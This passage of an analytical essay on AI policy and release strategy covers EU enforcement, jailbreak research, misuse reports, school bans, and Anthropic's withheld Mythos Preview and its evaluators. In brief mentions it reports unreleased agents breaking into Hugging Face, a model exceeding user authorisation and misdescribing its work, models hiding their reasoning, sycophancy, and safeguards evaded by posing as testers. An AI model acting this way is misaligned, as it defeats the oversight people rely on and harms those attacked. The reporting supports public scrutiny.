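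The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of them went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

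The first hard case concerned an unreleased model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, some lawyers argued that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the lawyers are right, developers can avoid the Act's safety rules by not releasing a model.

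In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that her staff had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, described the law as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, but this part of its enforcement has been reactive.

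*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners urged EU leaders to ensure the Act is fully enforced, with the Commission's questions followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers say about their own models. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses. The main duties were due to start in August 2026, but users of some high-risk systems now don't have to assess the effects on people's rights until December 2027.

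### The United States and Britain

On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his speeches had imitated his voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Altman, who was testifying, suggested that the government license the most powerful models, but Congress has not passed a law requiring such licenses.

President Joe Biden acted without Congress by issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government when they were training very large models, using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, a senior White House official, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry and cloned voices. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain, which Reed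 said gave him more to worry about. Released products clearly helped persuade Biden, but somebody could have shown him most of these things in a private demonstration.

The order lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the goal of federal policy. That June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July he signed orders to speed up the building of data centres. The companies that gained from the boom also have more money to spend on politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates friendly to the industry. Anthropic gave at least $20 million to a rival group that wants more regulation.

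Pro-industry groups did badly in the November 2026 elections, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Democrats won control of Congress and are likely to start by investigating technology companies. Observers don't expect a sweeping federal AI law soon.

British policy shifted towards safety and then partly back. When the government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, it wanted Britain to have its own frontier models and gave ChatGPT and Bard as examples. By autumn the taskforce was mainly studying the dangers. On 1 and 2 November the government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, sometimes before their release.

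The institute has lasted longer than the agreement between countries. It survived a change of government in 2024 and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That month, at a Paris summit that put much more emphasis on economic opportunity, Britain and the United States refused to sign the final declaration. The new British government had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill a year after taking office.

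Britain's AI Safety Institute can test models before release only if developers agree to give it access, which they can do without a public launch. But Britain probably wouldn't have built the institute in 2023 without ChatGPT. Researchers had been publishing warnings about advanced AI for years, and none had led a government to spend £100 million within months.

### What outsiders found in released models

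Public access lets researchers study a model without the developer's approval. Some study *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, described a way to produce jailbreaks automatically. The researchers used a downloadable model to search for strings of odd-looking text that made that model more likely to comply, then tried the strings on other companies' chatbots. The attacks succeeded up to 88% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 54% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2.

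The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and the companies blocked the particular strings, but this didn't fix the underlying weakness. In May 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute found that all five released models it tested were still highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

A stronger defence took longer. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers, separate AI systems that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In its own test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week, and one participant found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. In May 2025, 22 months after Zou and colleagues published their attack, Anthropic started using such classifiers on a new model, Claude Opus 4. The classifiers cover a narrow range of dangers, mainly help with chemical, biological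 and nuclear weapons.

This is a real defence, and outside research contributed to it. Zou and colleagues needed downloadable weights for their search, but approved researchers could have tested what it found on the other models under a limited release.

Another 2023 finding is better evidence for public access. Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages with about $200 worth of queries. OpenAI had tested its models before launch, and ChatGPT had been public for months before anyone reported this. The researchers gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing, and the company then restricted such requests.

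A few dozen approved testers might never have tried something so strange. But developers' terms of service can restrict this kind of research even on public products. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith.

### Misuse and harm that came with use

Developers can also see who is trying to misuse a released model. OpenAI's October 2025 report described a user, probably connected to the Chinese government, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Lyngaas and Sciutto report in *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals* that other users included scammers in Myanmar and hackers from Russia, North Korea and China, who mostly wanted help with ordinary tasks such as improving code or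 making fraudulent messages more convincing. OpenAI banned accounts and told reporters that attackers were refining old methods, not inventing new ones.

This information is about what real criminals choose to do, so no laboratory test could have produced it. But it was soon out of date. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The model did 80–90% of the work, and the hackers had got past its safeguards partly by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic's disclosure let defenders everywhere learn about the method, but the attackers had a capable model because Anthropic had released one.

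OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. This estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists, because it counts uses rather than losses, and one scammer can send the same message to thousands of people.

Some harm has come from ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and agree with them too readily. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and afterwards added tests for the problem. OpenAI learned from the release, but a few of its testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update.

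In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. A month after the lawsuit, it introduced parental controls. If the parents are right, OpenAI added this safety measure only after the harm it was meant to prevent.

Laws against sexual deepfakes came later still. A widely publicised app that digitally undressed women in photographs appeared in 2019, and the harm was obvious from the start. An EU ban on AI systems that make such images without consent started to apply seven years later, on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

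### New York's schools

Los Angeles schools blocked ChatGPT in December 2022. New York City, the largest school district in the United States, blocked it in January 2023, citing safety and accuracy. It lifted the block on 18 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). David Banks, who ran the city's schools, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked how AI could help pupils and teachers. Education Week (2023) reported that he and his staff had seen teachers at a middle school in Queens use ChatGPT in lessons.

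So far this looks like the process OpenAI describes. The district saw a risk, people tried the product, and the district changed its mind. *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023) reports that in October 2023 the district announced an AI policy laboratory to guide its schools.

But the district took until 24 March 2026 to publish preliminary citywide guidelines, and some schools wrote their own while they waited. Under the district's guidelines, teachers could use AI for translation but not to assign grades, while research by pupils needed caution (Gould, 2026, *NYC schools get AI guidance using 'red light, green light' model*). Most uses by pupils fell into the caution category, which left decisions to individual teachers. After strong protests, the district suspended the guidelines, and its new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that the draft had "missed the mark" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America’s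 Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*).

On 2 September 2026, New York City banned public school pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, from using generative AI in school for a year. Jones (2026) reports in *New York City Public Schools banning AI use through middle school* that the ban affects more than half a million children. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons. High schools will teach pupils about AI twice a year, and some will try a few approved tools. The same day, Los Angeles announced a one-year block for all its pupils.

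Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) quotes Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs an education charity, calling the new ban a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects richer children to learn about AI at home while poorer ones fall behind. Banks had used almost the same words about the first ban.

Public use was certainly necessary for the first decision, because schools would hardly have blocked a product their pupils couldn't get. But almost three years after announcing its policy laboratory, the district still lacked the evidence to settle whether AI helps young children learn, and the mayor said the city would spend the coming year studying AI's effects on children. Widespread use produces stories and opinions by itself, but getting evidence requires comparing pupils who use AI with pupils who don't.

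Schools elsewhere have made some progress, and at least 37 US states have official guidance on AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). The technical help teachers hoped for in 2023 was less successful. OpenAI released a tool for detecting AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it in July. By OpenAI's own figures, the tool caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

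### How fast the responses came

| Response | Months after ChatGPT's launch | What became of it by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York schools block ChatGPT | 1 | Lifted after about four months |
| Most US adults are mainly concerned about AI | 8 | Little change since |
| US executive order | 11 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 11 | Renamed |
| EU agreement on general-purpose models | 12 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
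| New York schools' AI guidelines | 40 | Suspended, then a one-year ban for younger pupils |
| EU powers to enforce its rules | 44 | Requests for information |

Governments made their main decisions within a year, which is fast for legislation. The best models hardly improved in the second half of that year. But by November 2025, the top score on Epoch's index had risen by nearly four times the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the EU still couldn't enforce the rules it had agreed on in 2023.

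The rules' detailed requirements are in a code of practice that the EU can update without passing a new law, so the rules aren't necessarily out of date. More than twenty companies have signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security. Some companies probably started preparing well before August 2026, so 44 months is a high estimate of how long adaptation takes.

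The break-even point depends on whether the true delay is closer to 12 months or 44. The earlier example assumed that preparation would speed up 18 months after a release. If the delay is 44 months and the other numbers stay the same, holding back a release for a year is better whenever releasing it would bring forward a danger four years away by more than three months. If the danger is less than 44 months away, any acceleration leaves society worse prepared.

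That calculation assumes that a release a few months later would lead to the same laws a few months later, but legislative schedules don't shift so easily. The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, and its term ended the following year. If the first hugely popular chatbot had arrived in May 2023, at the late end of the range estimated earlier, members would have had only weeks to write the separate duties for large models. They could still have added some in the final negotiations, but if they hadn't, the next law might have been years away, and a short delay to the release could have set back preparation by much longer.

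## Telling the public about a model without releasing it

Most of the Americans who became worried about AI in 2023 had never used ChatGPT. If hearing about a model is enough to worry people, a developer could describe a dangerous one without releasing it. Governments and defenders could start preparing, while rivals would lose no customers to it and have no outputs to distil. Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

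### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April with a system card, like the one OpenAI had published for GPT-4. The *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long and was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't making generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited, without human help, *zero-day vulnerabilities* (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. This skill could help software companies repair their products, but it could also help criminals break into them. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

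Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks were still low, and a footnote makes clear that it withheld the model for other reasons. Another developer with the same policy and test results could have sold its model.

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it didn't know what people would do with the model. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had a much more specific worry, because it had already seen its own model break into widely used software.

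The post *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* reconstructs the reasoning behind Anthropic's strategy. On this account, other developers will soon have models that are as good at hacking. Such models will favour defenders in the long run, but there will be a dangerous period before defenders have repaired existing software. Having the model first would help them get through it. The plan therefore works only if defenders can fix the flaws before other developers catch up.

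### What defenders found and fixed

Defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. In its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

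Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. These are its figures for flaws of high or critical severity:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reports a serious flaw | 6,202 |
| Security firms or Anthropic check the report | 1,752 |
| The flaw turns out to be real | 1,587 |
| The checkers agree that it is serious | 1,094 |
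| Anthropic tells the maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers fix it | 75 |

(The 530 include 175 that maintainers received without an independent check.)

Most of the model's reports were correct, but maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic expected many more fixes because maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write the fixes.

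In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic public-relations move. He thought it odd that maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic can't safely publish details of unfixed flaws, so outsiders have to wait months to check the evidence that the programme works.

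VulnCheck, a security company, tried to check it after five months. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, but its public ledgers didn't add up to that number and were inconsistent. For example, one listed 70 flaws from the standard public catalogue, while another listed 82. VulnCheck suspected that AI had helped write the ledger and that people hadn't reviewed it properly, though it still considered AI tools very useful for finding flaws. Even if all 421 fixes were real and all the flaws were serious, they would amount to about a ninth of the nearly 3,900 serious flaws Anthropic had expected from its scan by then.

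Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how serious those flaws were. It says the work went quickly mainly because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. It also says that Project Glasswing prompted many other organisations to search their code with models they could already buy. They could act on the announcement only because Anthropic and other developers had released earlier models.

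### How long the lead lasted

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test that gives a rough idea of how far ahead Mythos Preview was. In "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview. The April and May results below come from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

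| Results | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By this measure, anyone could soon use a model nearly as good at hacking as the one Anthropic was withholding. Three weeks is long enough for software maintainers to fix an average serious flaw, but only if they hear about it in the first week.

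Ten runs are too few to measure the gap in May. If the two models were equally good, a difference as large as 6 against 3 would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Both models completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average, according to a chart in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But in 3 of 10 runs, the newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. Mythos Preview was probably ahead of GPT-5.5, but these results don't show by how many months.

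The simulated networks are also easier to attack than many real ones, because they are small, the attacker starts with access to them, and nobody is defending them. AISI's test measures what a model can do, which may be more than a customer can get it to do once the developer has added safeguards. GPT-5.5's score therefore doesn't show that criminals could use all its skill.

The case shows that one company can keep a capability from the public only until another developer releases something similar. Releasing Mythos Preview on 7 April would have given the public this level of hacking skill about three weeks before GPT-5.5 did, so *d* in the earlier comparison was less than a month. The case doesn't show that disclosure sped up a rival, because OpenAI can't have built GPT-5.5 in response to an announcement made three weeks earlier. It also doesn't show that withholding the model slowed a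 rival down.

The newer version's score suggests that Anthropic also kept improving the model while withholding it. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model. In June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave selected partners the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. It may have finished better safeguards in the weeks between, as it had said it hoped to. Competition from GPT-5.5 could also have made it less willing to wait.

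### How governments reacted

AISI tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave it to partners. AISI reported in April that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice for organisations on using AI to find flaws.

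The US government worked with Anthropic for several weeks on expanding Project Glasswing. On 2 June, the company extended it to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

These governments started acting within two months, although the public couldn't use the model. This is good evidence that specialists can respond to disclosure and a limited release. But they already had the staff and authority to do so, in Britain's case probably because of ChatGPT's launch. None of these steps needed a new law, and passing one may require the kind of wide public concern that followed ChatGPT.

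### OpenAI's restricted and postponed models

OpenAI later restricted the most dangerous cyber functions in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it sold to everyone, and on 5 November released a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla considered highly severe. The model also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the widely used operating system Linux, including 588 that were previously unknown.

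The Firefox result is evidence against the theory that defenders need only a short head start. Mozilla had repaired hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview that spring, and about six months later a different model found dozens more, though some may have been in new code. If each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders need a head start every time. OpenAI also sent the Linux maintainers proposed fixes for 304 critical flaws, which could help with the shortage of people to write fixes.

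OpenAI had a different reason for shelving another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model kept to what users had authorised or with how it described its work to them. Giving such a model to trusted partners first wouldn't solve the problem, because the danger comes from the model, not its users. OpenAI released an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. We don't know whether the delay affected any rival's plans.

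Developers have also published results from models that outsiders cannot use. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced using a research version of Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, had been an open problem for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its mathematical library said they had verified the proof. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems.

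Publishing a proof gives mathematicians something useful without releasing the model. It also convinces rivals more than a benchmark score does, because they can check the proof themselves.

### Using an unreleased model for AI research

A developer that withholds a model can still use it to build the next one, and can do research with the computing power that customers would have used. This is probably the best reason to doubt that withholding a model slows a race.

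Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard about it. The company was worried enough to carry out a 24-hour safety review first, which it had never done before using a model internally. According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company later used the model quite broadly, often giving it more freedom and involving humans less often than with earlier models.

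How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the work AI can do. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. Research then goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times as fast. If AI does half the work ten times faster, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, research would only double in speed, because people would still have to do the other half, or wait for computers to finish experiments. A developer can therefore report large gains in programming and much smaller gains in research.

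Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. In April the company concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed it. The model had improved by more than the earlier trend predicted, but Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI doing research. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, which is the same rate as in the threshold.

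OpenAI published a different kind of figure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist proposed tracking *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower score is better. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

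On the perplexity measure OpenAI shared, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving long-standing problems in mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. OpenAI's next internal model scored better still.

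The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credited most of what looks like a sharp acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only some to automation. But Pachocki expected AI to produce a rush of advances "as soon as 2027". The score covers only *pretraining*, the first stage of training, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small.

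Both companies measured their own models, and both had reasons to want a particular result, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one may help a company avoid stricter safeguards or regulation. Their explanations suggest that AI research done by AI wasn't the main cause of their gains during most of 2026. METR's estimate is a reason to doubt that this was still true of Anthropic by the end of the year.

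Even a modest research speed-up from an unreleased model can matter. Anthropic used Mythos Preview or its successors internally for a little over three months before releasing a public version. If the models made Anthropic's research 20% faster, the company gained about three weeks, the same as the head start that defenders got before GPT-5.5.

But Anthropic would have used the model for research whether or not it released it. Withholding it changed only how much computing power Anthropic had left for research and whether rivals could use the model too. A public release might have made every developer's researchers faster, so withholding could slow the field while increasing the leader's advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead lets the leader take more care. A real company might not take more care, and outsiders can't easily see whether it does.

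### What outsiders lose

When the best models stay internal, the public depends on developers for information that soon goes out of date. AISI pointed out that its estimate of what AI can do can change with a later version of the same model. Anyone who prepared for the April version of Mythos Preview was preparing for a weaker attacker than the one AISI tested in May.

Outside researchers also can't test the model with strange inputs like those that exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT, and people outside AI companies can't learn how it would affect their work.

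Keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" either, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Mills also spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer thought the newest models could be released safely, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

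Nobody has published enough about these models for outsiders to check the employees' claims, but politicians still reacted to them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. They were responding to anonymous sources in a news article, which are a poor substitute for a developer's test results.

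### Proposals for required and verified disclosure

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed that developers tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, even if they haven't released it. Under this proposal, Mythos Preview would have been announced up to six weeks earlier. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Apollo Research's 2025 study of internal use, favoured giving sensitive information to selected outsiders, such as government agencies. That would reveal less to rivals but also do less to raise public awareness.

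California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state government summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU also has rules for the most capable models, but lawyers disagree about whether they apply before release.

Some company policies already cover internal models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

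Letting outsiders work inside a company is a way to check such decisions. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised to match it. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them.
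- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest *reinforcement learning* run, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

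Apollo can publish findings that make OpenAI look bad. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but it can't remove a finding just for being unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports a stricter rule for what employees tell the evaluators, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

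Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluating organisations could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

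Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Four months should allow a far better investigation, though the subject would be much larger.

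The evaluators might find out whether OpenAI's internal models are under control. But judging by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, none of them will measure how much those models speed up OpenAI's research or how far ahead of its rivals the company is. Anthropic's current policy makes a pause depend on whether it believes it has a significant lead. Evaluators who worked at several companies could confidentially compare the companies' models and tell each company only whether it was well ahead.

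### Objections to disclosure

Any disclosure detailed enough to be useful to the public will also be useful to rivals. Pachocki admitted that the perplexity figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He wants developers to agree on a score that none will pass until they can monitor their models well enough. It helps such an agreement if rivals can see each other's progress, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Without an agreement, a rival that learns it is slightly behind may speed up. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

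Disclosure can also be good advertising. Schneier thinks press coverage of Project Glasswing wrongly convinced people that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at carrying out attacks, but they don't compare how well models find flaws in real software. Anthropic also released a public version within about two months, which fits the scare-then-release pattern that Marcus criticises. A required report in a standard format would be harder to use as advertising. But frightening news doesn't always improve a company's reputation with investors. Anthropic had just listed on the stock market, and in early trading on the day Mills's article came out, its shares fell below their initial price for the first time, though other news may have contributed.

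The people who get access to a withheld model also gain an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic chose partners that were important to other people's security, so when Mozilla fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who uses Firefox. But some of the benefit stayed with the partners. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, while other banks faced the same kind of fraud without the model. Nobody outside Anthropic had a formal say in which banks got access.
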